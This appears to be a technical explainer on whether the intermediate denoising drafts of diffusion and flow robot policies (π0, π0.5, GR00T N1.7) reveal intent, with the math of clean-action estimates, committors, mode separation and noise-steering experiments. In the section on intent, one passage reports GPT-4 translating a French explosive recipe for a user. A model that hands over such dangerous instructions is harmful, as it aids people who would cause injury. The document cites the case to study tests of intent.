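# Reading the unfinished plans of diffusion and flow robot policies as evidence of intent

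## How these policies turn noise into a plan, and what would count as intent

A robot policy is a trained neural network that takes in what a robot observes, often along with a written instruction, and returns movements. Diffusion policies and flow policies, two closely related families, start from random numbers and revise them over several steps into a short sequence of motor commands. Engineers can save the version from each step, which gives them a series of drafts of a movement the robot has not yet made. Whether these drafts show what the robot is trying to do depends partly on how they arise and partly on what counts as intent.

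Suppose a robot arm can reach a cup behind a box by passing the box on the left or the right. The people who demonstrated the task chose each side about half the time. Each of these distinct ways to act in the same scene is called a mode. A network that outputs the average demonstrated movement would drive the arm into the box.

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offered a way around this problem and began the current line of work. It used an existing method for generating images to generate robot movements. Across 15 tasks, it beat earlier methods by an average of 46.9%. In one task, Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and from some positions it can go around the block on either side. The new policy went left and right about equally often and kept to one side within each run. Earlier methods favoured one side or wavered between the two.

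### From noise to movement

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a large policy of this kind. The policy takes two or three camera images, the angles of the robot's joints and a command in plain language. In one call, it produces an action chunk, which is the next 50 motor commands with up to 18 numbers in each. This chunk is the plan, so for the arm and the cup, a plan is a grid of up to 900 numbers. The starting noise is a grid of the same shape, filled with random draws from a bell curve.

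Training teaches the network to get from one grid to the other. Call the noise $x_0$ and a demonstrated chunk $x_1$. The training program picks a number $s$ between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

$$x_s = s\,x_1 + (1-s)\,x_0$$

Here $s$ is the denoising time, running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished plan), and $x_s$ is an intermediate sample. As $s$ rises, the blend moves from noise to demonstration in a straight line, at the constant velocity $x_1 - x_0$. The network receives the blend, the value of $s$ and the observation $o$, and training adjusts it to output that velocity with as little squared error as possible:

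$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_s, s, o) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2$$

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, give this formula for two widely studied policies, and *ScaleVLA* (2026) uses it in a model of up to 552 billion parameters. (Readers who go back to the *π0* paper will find the velocity printed as noise minus action. The paper's own update rule needs the opposite sign.)

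The network's input doesn't identify which demonstration is behind a given blend. For example, suppose the plan is just one number, the sideways position of the hand as it passes the box, with −1 for left and +1 for right. A left-going demonstration blended with a noise draw of 0.4 gives −0.3 at the halfway mark, and its velocity is −1.4. A right-going demonstration blended with a draw of −1.6 also gives −0.3, but its velocity is +2.6. The network gets the same input in both cases, so the output with the least squared error is the average of the two velocities, weighted by how likely each case is. A draw of 0.4 is about 3.3 times as likely as a draw of −1.6, so the ideal output is roughly −0.47. That still points left, at about a third of the speed of the left-going case.

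To generate a plan, the policy has no demonstration to blend in. It starts from fresh noise and takes small steps along the velocity that the network outputs:

$$x_{s+\delta} = x_s + \delta\, v_\theta(x_s, s, o)$$

π0 takes ten steps, so $\delta = 0.1$; ScaleVLA takes four. At any step, following the current velocity for all the remaining time gives the clean-action estimate, the finished plan that the network predicts from the unfinished one.

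Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Much Ado About Noising* that a flow policy's finished plan is a deterministic function of the starting noise and the observation. With the scene and the instruction held fixed, the starting noise alone determines whether the arm's plan goes left or right.

Diffusion Policy's network instead predicts the noise in the current sample, and each step subtracts a scaled part of that prediction. The original procedure then adds a small amount of fresh noise before the next step. Chi and colleagues say that the starting noise helps select the mode in which a plan settles, while the fresh noise lets a sample move from one mode to another. Two runs with the same scene and the same starting noise can therefore end on different sides of the box. Using a faster procedure, DDIM, they trained with 100 steps and generated plans with 10, in about a tenth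 of a second. DDIM can omit the fresh noise, in which case the starting noise again determines the plan for a given scene.

Each trained policy has to be checked to see whether it keeps both routes open. Pan and colleagues drew many plans from a flow policy in Push-T at the position where left and right are equally good, and every plan went to the same side. They also had the robot execute the average of 64 plans drawn from different starting noises. If the policy had two real modes, the average should have performed very badly, but the score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. These results seem to conflict with the even split in the 2023 paper, but the two groups used different generation procedures and different trained networks, so both observations can be correct.

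### Two kinds of time

Denoising time is separate from time in the physical world, though the two are easy to confuse. Black and colleagues use one index for the robot's timesteps and another for the denoising steps. They report that π0's ten denoising steps take 27 milliseconds in total on a consumer graphics card. For a robot that runs at 50 commands a second, the resulting plan covers one second of movement.

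An intermediate sample at $s = 0.5$ is thus a noisy version of all fifty commands for the second, not a plan for the first half of the movement. If the draft shifts to the left between $s = 0.3$ and $s = 0.4$, the arm has not changed course. Nor has the policy received new information about the box, because it processes the camera images once per plan and reuses the result at every denoising step.

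Once the robot starts to move, it usually executes only part of the plan before observing again and generating a new one. This is called replanning. Chi and colleagues describe it with three lengths: how many past observations the policy receives, how many future commands it generates, and how many of those commands the robot executes before replanning. Executing very few makes the movement inconsistent, while executing many makes the robot slow to react. Executing eight worked best on most of their tasks. π0 executes 25 of its 50 commands on fast robots and 16 on slower ones, without using new camera images to correct them along the way.

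At least half of every π0 plan is therefore never executed. The next plan starts from new noise, and nothing in the basic procedure forces it to agree with the last one. Once the arm has moved left, it tends to stay on the left. From its new position the demonstrations mostly continue that way, so the new observation favours the left for almost any starting noise. Early on, while the arm is still centred in front of the box, the observation favours the left less strongly, and the next plan can more easily switch sides.

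### The policies in current experiments

Most recent experiments use a few large models. Two of them are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on a model already trained on images and text.

*π0.5* (2025) describes a successor to π0 that handles long household jobs. Given an instruction such as "put away the dishes", the model first generates a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then runs ten denoising steps conditioned on those words. This produces both a written subtask and a series of unfinished action plans, but the two are not guaranteed to match.

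GR00T N1.7, released in April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), has 3 billion parameters in two parts. One processes the images and the instruction, and the other, a 32-layer network, turns noise into motor commands. According to Wulff and Cangelosi, the words of the instruction reach this second part only at every fourth layer by default. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026) documents a version for moving an apple, fine-tuned on 402 demonstrations that people recorded by steering a humanoid robot with a headset.

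World-action models learn to predict future images as well as actions. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) sorts them by how the two predictions connect. Some first generate images of the future, then use a separate network to work out the movements that would lead there. Others use the internal features of a video model without finishing the images, generate images and actions jointly, or predict images only as an extra training task. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the field has moved towards joint designs, some of which denoise video and actions together. When a model denoises both together, its unfinished plan comes with an unfinished image of the expected result. Other world-action models produce no image to inspect when they run. FastWAM, for example, drops explicit image prediction after training.

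### Forecasting a plan, forecasting behaviour, showing an aim

Suppose someone stops the denoising at $s = 0.4$ and finds that the draft leans left. They could draw three conclusions, each stronger than the last. The first is a plan forecast, that the finished plan will pass the box on the left. The second is a behaviour forecast, that the arm will actually pass on the left, or reach the cup, after any replanning, slipping and bumping along the way. The third is that the draft reveals an aim, an outcome the policy would keep pursuing if circumstances changed, for instance if someone blocked the left side or moved the cup.

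Each needs its own kind of evidence. Anyone with the network and some recorded observations can check thousands of plan forecasts without a robot. Checking behaviour forecasts requires complete runs, on a robot or in simulation. Even perfect forecasts of both kinds are not enough to show an aim, because they only cover what happens when nobody interferes. A marble halfway down a chute, for example, is entirely predictable but has no aim.

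These policies call for particular caution because the training formula above compares velocities with demonstrated movements and has no term for the cup. A policy could learn to pursue the cup because that is an efficient way to reproduce what people did. Or it could instead learn which movements go with which camera images. In familiar scenes, the two would look alike.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent in a way that separates such cases. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is part of its reason for acting as it does. The test is to suppose that some other action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. If that action would then be just as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. In the paper's example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He would leave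 the garage alone if the money were certain to arrive anyway, so he intended to get the money. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

In the formal version, an agent follows policy $\pi$ and could have followed an alternative $\hat\pi$. The agent intends the outcomes $Y$, in a set of circumstances $W$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi \mid W}\big]$$

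where $U$ is the agent's utility and the subscript means that, in those circumstances, $Y$ takes the value it would have had under $\pi$. A further condition keeps side effects out: no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances may satisfy the inequality.

Suppose the policy does aim at the cup. Under this definition, passing on the left is not intended when compared with taking the route on the right, because the right would have been just as good without any guarantee. But getting past the box is an intended means to the cup when compared with standing still. Because the result depends on which alternatives are considered, Ward and colleagues include the set of alternatives in the definition. A draft can therefore forecast "left" with complete accuracy, for both the plan and the behaviour, even when the choice of left over right came from the starting noise and served no aim.

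A robot policy may not have a utility function, and if it does, nobody can look it up. For such cases the paper offers a behavioural test, in which experimenters fix the outcome from outside and see whether the behaviour changes. It applies the test to an agent in the video game CoinRun that had trained on levels with the coin always at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin had therefore not been its reason for moving right, even though it had reliably collected coins until then. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its behaviour and so passed the test.

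The equivalent test for the arm is to put the cup in its gripper at the start. If the arm still sets off around the box, it was not moving in order to hold the cup. If it stays put, the result is harder to interpret, since an unfamiliar scene can disrupt a policy for reasons unrelated to any aim. Ward and colleagues ran into this problem with the language model GPT-4, which translated a French recipe for an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user the recipe. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test matches the definition for agents that maximise their utility under every intervention and change course only for a strict gain, but imitation training guarantees neither condition. A single change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence of intent. The evidence is much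 stronger if a policy goes right when the left is blocked, follows the cup when it moves and stops once it has the cup.

Of the three conclusions, only the one about an aim requires intention in this sense, and no number of recordings from an undisturbed scene can establish it. Unfinished plans can still serve as the behaviour that such a test compares before and after a change. The comparison must account for the starting noise. Ward and colleagues treat a random policy as a deterministic one with a private random seed, and a flow policy's starting noise is exactly such a seed. Unless the experimenter reuses the same noise or draws many plans both before and after the change, a switch from left to right may only reflect a different draw of the noise.

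In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on four policies in simulation. They left the scene as it was and changed the instruction to name a different object that was also visible and within reach. All four policies succeeded in at least 98% of trials with the original instructions, but with the new ones they mostly went for the old object.

| Policy | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
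|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |

Physical robots running π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 behaved much the same way. Probes, small models trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activations, could still recover the newly named object, so the instruction was not simply lost. An observer who read an early draft of the plan might have been right nearly every time that the robot was going for the soup can, but wrong to conclude that it was doing so because someone had asked for it.

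The results leave open whether these policies aim at the original object. Their persistence looks like an aim, but because the object stayed in place, a habitual movement triggered by the scene would produce the same numbers. Moving the object would help to tell the two apart, because a policy that aims at the object should follow it to the new place, while a memorised movement would end at the empty spot.

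## What an unfinished plan contains, and when its outcome is fixed

An intermediate sample is mostly noise for much of the process, so an observer learns little by looking at it directly. The clean-action estimate is more useful.

With the scene and instruction held fixed, the network's ideal output is an average velocity:

$$v(x,s) = \mathbb{E}[x_1 - x_0 \mid x_s = x]$$

where the bar means "given that the sample is $x$". Solving the blending rule $x_s = s\,x_1 + (1-s)\,x_0$ for the noise gives $x_0 = (x_s - s\,x_1)/(1-s)$, and so $x_1 - x_0 = (x_1 - x_s)/(1-s)$. The sample itself is known, so only the finished plan $x_1$ needs averaging:

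$$v(x,s) = \frac{1}{1-s}\Big(\mathbb{E}[x_1 \mid x_s = x] - x\Big)$$

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, derive this formula for action chunks. Rearranging it gives

$$x + (1-s)\,v(x,s) = \mathbb{E}[x_1 \mid x_s = x]$$

The left side is the clean-action estimate, which is the sample plus its velocity multiplied by the remaining time. The right side is the average of all finished plans still possible, weighted toward those that fit the sample better.

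In the arm and cup example, a sample of −0.3 at the halfway mark had an ideal velocity of about −0.47, so the estimate is −0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.47), or about −0.54. No demonstration put the hand there, because they all passed at −1 or +1. The estimate is the average of those two positions, weighted by a 77% chance of left (−1) and a 23% chance of right (+1).

The same average underlies diffusion policies, whose networks predict noise instead of velocity. *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics via Data Geometry and Denoisers* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this average is the only part of the velocity that depends on the data, and the rest follows from the sample and the denoising time.

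### Why early estimates fall between modes

At $s = 0$ the sample is pure noise and contains no information about any demonstration. Each plan is still as likely as it was originally, so the ideal estimate is the average of all the plans for that scene, whatever the noise. For the arm, this average runs straight into the box, so someone who drew it over the camera image would see a collision that the policy might never produce.

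Wan and colleagues prove that the estimate always stays within the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every finished plan. This is a weak restriction, because the hull includes all the space between the modes. They also describe how a sample moves in a deterministic flow, first towards the mean of all the data, then towards a local cluster, and finally towards a single point. An early move towards the mean is therefore normal, even when the finished plan is far from it.

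Averaging also distorts timing. Suppose half of the possible plans close the gripper at the tenth command and half at the thirtieth. The average plan then holds the gripper half closed for twenty commands, which no demonstrator did. Rao and colleagues found this kind of choice when they plotted the velocity field of a fine-tuned π0.5. Plans formed one tight group while the arm approached a mug. At the start of the grasp, the field split into separate regions because the policy could close the gripper immediately, later or not at all.

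An estimate near the middle can thus come from two very different situations. Perhaps there is no box and every plan goes roughly straight ahead, or perhaps half go left and half go right. The average is the same in both, but the spread of the possible plans is not. Rao and colleagues derive this spread from the velocity field:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1 \mid x_s = x) = \frac{(1-s)^2}{s}\,\big(I + (1-s)\,J\big)$$

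Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $J$ is a table of how each number in the velocity changes with each number in the sample. For a 900-number plan, $J$ has 810,000 entries. One existing way to obtain the spread takes as much computation as tens of extra network runs, so Rao and colleagues propose the bending of the path as a substitute that takes less.

### Two modes in numbers

The one-number version of the problem has an exact solution. Let the finished plan be −1 or +1 with equal probability. Blending +1 with noise gives samples that follow a bell curve centred on $s$ with standard deviation $1-s$. Blending −1 gives the same curve centred on $-s$. Comparing the heights of the two curves at $x$ gives the probability of +1:

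$$P(x_1 = +1 \mid x_s = x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2sx/(1-s)^2}}$$

The estimate is this probability minus the probability of −1, which simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1 \mid x_s = x] = \tanh\!\left(\frac{sx}{(1-s)^2}\right)$$

For a sample at $x = 0.5$:

| Denoising time $s$ | Probability of +1 | Clean-action estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

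The sample is the same in every row, but it is stronger evidence at higher $s$, where the blend contains more of the demonstration and less noise. A value of 0.5 shifts the log-odds 63 times as much at $s = 0.7$ as at $s = 0.1$.

In a real run the sample moves too. With an exact network, no added noise and very small steps, a starting value of 0.5 falls to about 0.45 at $s = 0.1$ and 0.38 at $s = 0.3$. It then rises to 0.40 at $s = 0.5$ and 0.61 at $s = 0.7$, and finishes at 1. Someone watching only the sample would see it drift towards the box for the first third of the process.

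The example is more realistic than it looks. *Tessellations of Semi-Discrete Flow Matching* (Pierret, Hurault and colleagues, 2026) studies exact flow matching when only a finite number of outputs are possible. It proves that the part of the noise perpendicular to the space spanned by those outputs shrinks away without affecting which output emerges. So if a scene allows exactly two plans, only the sample's position along the line joining them determines which one emerges, even when each plan has 900 numbers.

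### Continuing with fresh noise

A sampler is the procedure that turns the network's outputs into a finished plan. It is random if it adds fresh noise as it runs, as in the original Diffusion Policy, and deterministic if it adds none, as in π0. A probability of 0.65 in the table means something different for each type of sampler.

If we restart the random sampler a thousand times from a sample saved at $s = 0.3$, the share of runs that end at +1 estimates the committor. The committor is the probability that generation, continued from this sample, ends in that mode.

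The table gives the probability that the demonstration went right, given the sample that the demonstration and some noise produced. This is a Bayesian posterior about how the sample was made, whereas the committor describes what the sampler will do next. Bozorgnia (2026), in *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem*, proves that the two are equal when the network is exact and the sampler is random.

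This happens because the random sampler reverses the process of adding noise. If we gradually added noise to a huge number of demonstrations and kept only the histories that pass through the saved sample, those histories, played backwards, would have the same statistics as the sampler's runs from that point. The runs therefore end in left-going and right-going plans in the same proportions as the histories do, so about 650 of the thousand restarts end at +1.

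The committor changes during a run, but its expected future value always equals its present value. As a result, if a mode has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at some point, then with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon$ it stays the most likely mode for the rest of the run. The mode can lose its lead only if its probability falls to one half, which means the combined probability of the other modes must rise from at most $\varepsilon$ to one half. That combined probability is never negative, and its expected future value also equals its present value, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $k$ is at most $1/k$. Here $k$ is at least $1/(2\varepsilon)$, so the chance is at most $2\varepsilon$.

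For the sample at $s = 0.5$, where +1 has a probability of 0.88, the guarantee is 76%. At $s = 0.1$ it is only about 6%, so a slight early lead guarantees almost nothing. The chance that the run ends in another mode is at most $\varepsilon$, which is half the upper bound on the chance of losing the lead, even temporarily.

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, use a related test. They stop a run at some point, copy the sample, continue both copies with independent noise and check whether they end in the same class. If the committor is $q$, the two copies agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 50%, 54%, 79% and over 99% for the four samples in the table. The test requires some way to recognise the modes, but not a formula for the posterior or an exact network. Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and Chen (2026), in *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal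 Diffusion Models*, applied it to a trained generator of handwritten digits and used an image classifier to determine whether the copies agreed.

### Continuing without it

Most current robot policies have a deterministic sampler. *WAMotor* (2026), a paper on speeding up world-action models, describes flow matching with no added noise as the method most of these models use. If someone copies a sample from such a policy and continues both copies, they give the same plan, even at $s = 0$, so the committor is either 0 or 1 from the start.

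In the two-mode example, the sign of the starting noise determines which mode the sample reaches. A sample that starts at exactly zero stays there by symmetry, and paths cannot cross, so every sample that starts above zero ends at +1. The run that started at 0.5 was therefore already certain to end at +1 at $s = 0.1$, when the posterior probability of +1 was still only 0.53.

Both numbers are correct. Of the noised demonstrations that pass through that point, 53% went right, as do 53% of random continuations. All deterministic runs through the same point go right. Using 0.53 to forecast what a flow policy will do therefore makes the outcome seem far less certain than it is. Anyone who has the network can determine the outcome by finishing the calculation.

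Unequal modes cause a worse problem, because the early estimate can point to the wrong side. Suppose three quarters of the demonstrations went right. At $s = 0$ the estimate is +0.5 for every draw of noise, including the lowest quarter of draws (those below −0.67), all of which will end on the left. A run that starts at −1 reaches about −0.85 by $s = 0.1$, where the posterior probability of right is still 71% and the clean-action estimate is about +0.42. The posterior doesn't begin to favour left until about $s = 0.4$, although the deterministic run was going left all along. Bozorgnia proves that, for two modes, the region where the posterior favours the more common one is always larger than the region from which the deterministic sampler reaches it.

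Over many draws of starting noise, both samplers still produce each mode in the right proportion. They differ in which samples lead where.

With two equally likely plans, an observer could ignore the estimate and read the outcome from the starting noise. With more plans, the rule quickly becomes complicated. Pierret and colleagues divide the space of starting noise into cells, one for each possible output, and prove that every cell is a single connected piece without holes. But in an example with four outputs, the cells have curved edges and dents, and Bozorgnia computed a curved boundary with only three outputs. A finished plan can even lie outside its own cell, so picking the plan nearest to the noise can give the wrong answer.

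Moving all the plans further apart by the same factor leaves these cells unchanged, but it changes how soon the posterior concentrates on one plan. The distance between modes therefore affects when the outcome becomes visible in the sample, but not which outcome a given draw of noise produces. This is exact only for the ideal network. Experiments that alter the starting noise of robot policies show how closely trained networks match it.

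Copying a sample is useless with a deterministic sampler because every copy produces the same output. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, instead start from a finished output, add random noise up to a chosen level and generate again from there. The added noise supplies the randomness that the sampler lacks. If a left-going plan still goes left when regenerated from a given noise level, a sample at that level usually retains the plan's direction.

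### When modes separate

Biroli and colleagues divide generation with a random sampler into three regimes. In the first, a run may still end in any class. In the second, its class is fixed but the details remain open. They call the transition between these two regimes speciation. In the third, if the network has fitted its training set exactly, the run converges on a single training example. Li and Chen call a narrow stretch of the process a critical window if some feature of the output is fixed during it, such as the main object in an image or the background colour.

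The timing depends mainly on how far apart the modes are compared with the noise. For two equally likely plans, let $a$ be half the distance between them. The noise level, measured in the same units as the plans, is $(1-s)/s$. While it is above $a$, the noisy samples form one hump. Once it drops below $a$, they form two, which happens at

$$s = \frac{1}{1+a}$$

When the plans are at −1 and +1, the split comes at $s = 0.5$. It would come at $s = 0.33$ if they were twice as far apart, and at $s = 0.67$ if they were half as far apart.

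Distance here is measured across all the numbers in the plan. If two plans differ in only one command, by 0.3 on either side of the midpoint, their modes separate at about $s = 0.77$. If they differ by the same amount in all fifty commands, $a$ rises to about 2.1 and the modes separate at $s = 0.32$. Taking a different route around a box changes more commands than closing the gripper slightly later, so the theory predicts that the route will usually show first. Distance is measured in the units of the scaled commands used in training, so centimetres on the table are not a reliable guide.

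For more general data, Biroli and colleagues tie the speciation time to the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. The transition becomes abrupt in the limit of very many dimensions, but it is gradual in the one-number example. If we count a sample as undecided when its committor lies between 25% and 75%, nearly all samples are undecided at $s = 0.1$, about 76% at $s = 0.3$, 27% at $s = 0.5$ and 1% at $s = 0.7$. In π0, most of this change would take four denoising steps. ScaleVLA's steps are 0.25 apart, so a recording could easily miss the transition.

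How often each mode occurs also affects when a second peak appears. If right-going plans outnumber left-going ones three to one, the distribution of noisy samples has no separate peak for the left-going mode until about $s = 0.59$, even though a quarter of the runs will end in that mode.

One process can have several windows. Suppose the arm can pass the box on the left or right, and high or low on either side, and the high and low paths are much closer together than the left and right ones. Adding a little noise to a left-high plan and regenerating returns a left-high plan. More noise returns a left plan at either height, and still more returns any of the four kinds. Li and Chen prove that generation from nested groups like these resolves the choices in sequence, and that the gap between one choice and the next grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the distances. They assume that the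 network is perfect and that each mode is a compact cluster.

World-action models that denoise video and actions together could, in principle, settle the two at different times. Albrychiewicz and colleagues modelled pairs of linked outputs and found that the features the outputs shared stabilised before their differences did. They confirmed this gap on pairs of digits, which are very different from robot video. *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap* (2026) measures the gap in a larger image generator. Two linked copies run together up to a chosen step and then separately with fresh noise, and the settling time is the point at which the similarity of the final images rises most steeply.

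A statement that a plan "was settled at $s = 0.4$" is incomplete without the method of measurement. Bozorgnia shows that even with two equally likely points, reasonable definitions give different times. The density of noisy samples splits into two humps at one noise level, but the random sampler's average push starts to drive samples away from the midpoint at a higher noise level, which comes earlier in generation. If the points are far enough apart, the deterministic field pushes samples away from the midpoint throughout generation, so it has no transition. Counting humps can also mislead, because three equally likely plans at the corners of an equilateral triangle briefly produce a fourth hump in the centre, where there is no plan.

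### When the network is only approximate

All of these results assume an exact network, but small errors need not do much harm. Bozorgnia proves that, down to a chosen low noise level, the average error in the committor is at most proportional to the network's accumulated error. For the two points at −1 and +1, Bozorgnia added a constant error to the score, which gives the direction in which noisy samples become more common. At roughly $s = 0.4$, an error of 0.02 changed the committor by less than 0.01 on average and changed the favoured mode for under 1% of samples. An error of 0.25 changed the committor by 0.07 and the favoured mode for almost 10% of samples.

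The overall size of the error can be a poor guide to when the modes separate, though. Causin and Marta (2026) show in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* that, to a first approximation, only the error along the direction in which the modes separate changes the noise level of the split. They trained six small networks on pictures of trousers and sneakers, reduced to 30 numbers each. Four networks had errors of about 1%, and in these the two classes separated at close to the correct noise level. The two smallest had errors of 4% and 5%, concentrated in the direction that separates the classes, and the classes did not separate anywhere in the range searched. In a robot policy, an error of this kind could remove a choice that the demonstrations contained, even if the average training error was low.

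Causin and Marta also argue that one hump divides neatly into two only when the data are perfectly symmetrical. In their clothing images, the first hump continued into one mode and a second hump appeared beside it. Left and right are rarely exactly equivalent in a scene, so an early lean to one side may just reflect a slight imbalance in the demonstrations.

The first split may also reflect a difference other than the one the observer cares about. With trousers and sneakers, it matched the difference between the classes almost exactly, but with pullovers and coats it was nearly unrelated to that difference, and both new modes contained plenty of each garment. The coats varied more among themselves than they differed from pullovers. Similarly, two fast plans for different cups might resemble each other more than a fast and a slow plan for the same cup. The unfinished plan would then settle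 the speed before the target, and a clear early split would not show which cup the robot was going for.

Networks also tend to learn a smoother function than the exact one, which can turn an average into a final output. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) reports finished samples in the empty space between modes. Replacing the learned score with the true one eliminated these samples. The smoothing can also be useful. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, finds that it lets a model produce new data between its training examples. A robot needs to interpolate between demonstrations of a reach to slightly different places, but not between paths around opposite sides of a box. An estimate that points into the box is expected at $s = 0.1$, but if it still does so near $s = 1$, the arm may be about to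 hit the box.

For robots, it is unclear even what an exact network would be. Camera images almost never repeat, so the training data usually contain only one action chunk for each recorded observation. A network that fitted those data perfectly would return that chunk whatever the noise, so there would not be multiple modes. A policy can produce either of two routes from the same observation only because the network generalizes across similar scenes, and nobody can write down the resulting distribution.

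Experimenters can test the network against itself. If its estimates are true averages, the mean of many random continuations from a sample should match the clean-action estimate at that sample. They should also check that the modes exist in the trained policy. The plans from Pan and colleagues' Push-T policy all went to the same side, so the committor for that side is close to 1 before denoising begins, and predicting the side correctly at an early step takes no skill.

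## What happens when the starting noise or the unfinished plan is changed

To find out whether the starting noise or the unfinished plan causes a behaviour, an experimenter has to change one of them while keeping the scene and the instruction the same, and see whether the robot does something different. Recordings of undisturbed runs can only show that a certain kind of noise or unfinished plan tends to come before a certain behaviour.

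### Which noise leads to which route

For a given scene, a deterministic sampler divides the space of starting noise into regions, one for each mode. Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *MOSS* that for an ideal flow policy these regions don't overlap, and that the share of noise draws that fall in each region equals the share of plans that belong to its mode.

They also prove that a small change to a draw deep inside a region doesn't change which mode the plan ends in. Let $\gamma$ be the distance from a finished plan to the boundary between its mode and the others. Every draw of noise within $e^{-\Lambda}\gamma$ of the original leads to the same mode, where $\Lambda$ limits how much the velocity field can stretch or squeeze distances during generation. In the earlier example with plans at −1 and +1, the border in the noise is at zero. A draw of 0.5 could fall to 0.1 and still end at +1,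 but lowering a draw of 0.02 by 0.03 would make it end at −1.

The borders are less sharp in a trained network, whose finished plan differs from the ideal one by some error. The mode is guaranteed to stay the same only if that error is smaller than $\gamma$. Ma and colleagues list several causes of larger error: too few demonstrations, an uneven mix of modes, a network too smooth to change its output sharply at a border, and too few denoising steps.

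An ordinary flow policy reached the goal in 939 of 1,000 runs of a simulated navigation task with four routes through a wall. The first plan in each run had eight two-dimensional moves. Because the routes differ mainly in height, the analysis of the successful runs used only the eight vertical numbers in that plan's starting noise. The average of these numbers rose steadily from the lowest route to the highest.

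This is only a correlation, so the researchers then moved the centre of the noise to each route's average, kept its usual spread, and ran the policy 100 times from each new centre.

| Centre of the vertical noise | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Route 4 | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the 939 successful runs) | 20% | 26% | 28% | 26% | – |
| −0.303 (average for route 1) | 62% | 27% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
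| −0.182 (average for route 2) | 52% | 29% | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| 0.135 (average for route 3) | 6% | 15% | 34% | 43% | 2% |
| 0.286 (average for route 4) | 3% | 8% | 29% | 56% | 4% |

The noise clearly influences the route, but it didn't reliably select the middle routes. Noise centred on the average for route 2 produced route 1 almost twice as often as route 2. Shifting the noise worked more like a general push down or up than a choice of one region.

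Some of this overlap would appear even with a perfect network. The theorem covers one plan for one observation, but each run contains several plans. Each later plan normally starts from new noise, which can also affect the route. The record also leaves out the horizontal half of the noise.

The size of the effect suggests that Ma and colleagues shifted the noise for every plan in a run, rather than only the first, though they do not say which. If the shift was the same in all eight vertical numbers, centring the noise on route 2 moved their average by about half a standard deviation. Route 1 made up 19% of the original 1,000 runs. Even if the first plan's noise completely determined the route, a shift of that size in the first plan alone could raise a 19% outcome to 36% at most, but the observed figure was 52%. So the test probably shows the effect of shifting the noise throughout a run,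 and it is weaker evidence that the first plan determines the route.

*MOSS* mainly aims to make the noise a reliable control. During training, each mode gets its own cluster of starting noise. The clusters move apart in situations where the demonstrations diverge, and merge where the demonstrations look alike. The network never receives the name of the mode. In three tasks on a physical robot, with 20 trials per requested mode, the robot completed the task in the requested way 84% of the time on average. A policy that received the mode as an extra input did so 41% of the time, and it never picked up the radish first when asked to. In a policy trained like *MOSS*, anyone who knows the clusters can usually read the requested mode from the noise before denoising begins. However, the method needs demonstrations labelled by mode, and most policies aren't trained this way.

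### The same push in every scene

In the navigation test, low noise was associated with low routes. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *ε̃*, found a similar pattern in three large policies: π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They generated many plans for each scene and measured how each plan deviated from the scene's average. A given draw of noise tended to push the plan in much the same direction whatever the scene or instruction. Reversing the sign of every number in the noise tended to reverse the push.

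The starting noise pushes each motor command in the direction of that command's average noise over the timesteps of the plan. For example, if the ten noise values for sideways movement in a ten-step plan average +0.3, the finished plan will tend to go further to the positive side than usual. Random noise averages zero in the long run, but the average of ten draws has a standard deviation of about 0.32.

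Lee and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the plans for a scene follow a single bell curve, with average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ between timesteps. An exact sampler then produces

$$x_1 = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} x_0$$

The scene and the instruction determine $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, while $x_0$ is the same noise in every scene. In smooth movements, neighbouring timesteps vary together, so $\Sigma^{1/2}$ damps noise that jumps up and down from step to step and lets through noise that points the same way throughout.

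They tested this with 64 draws of noise and 120 combinations of scene and instruction. They averaged each draw's push over all 120 combinations and compared its direction with the average of the noise. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the match was 0.98 for π0, 0.96 for π0.5 and 0.87 for GR00T N1.7.

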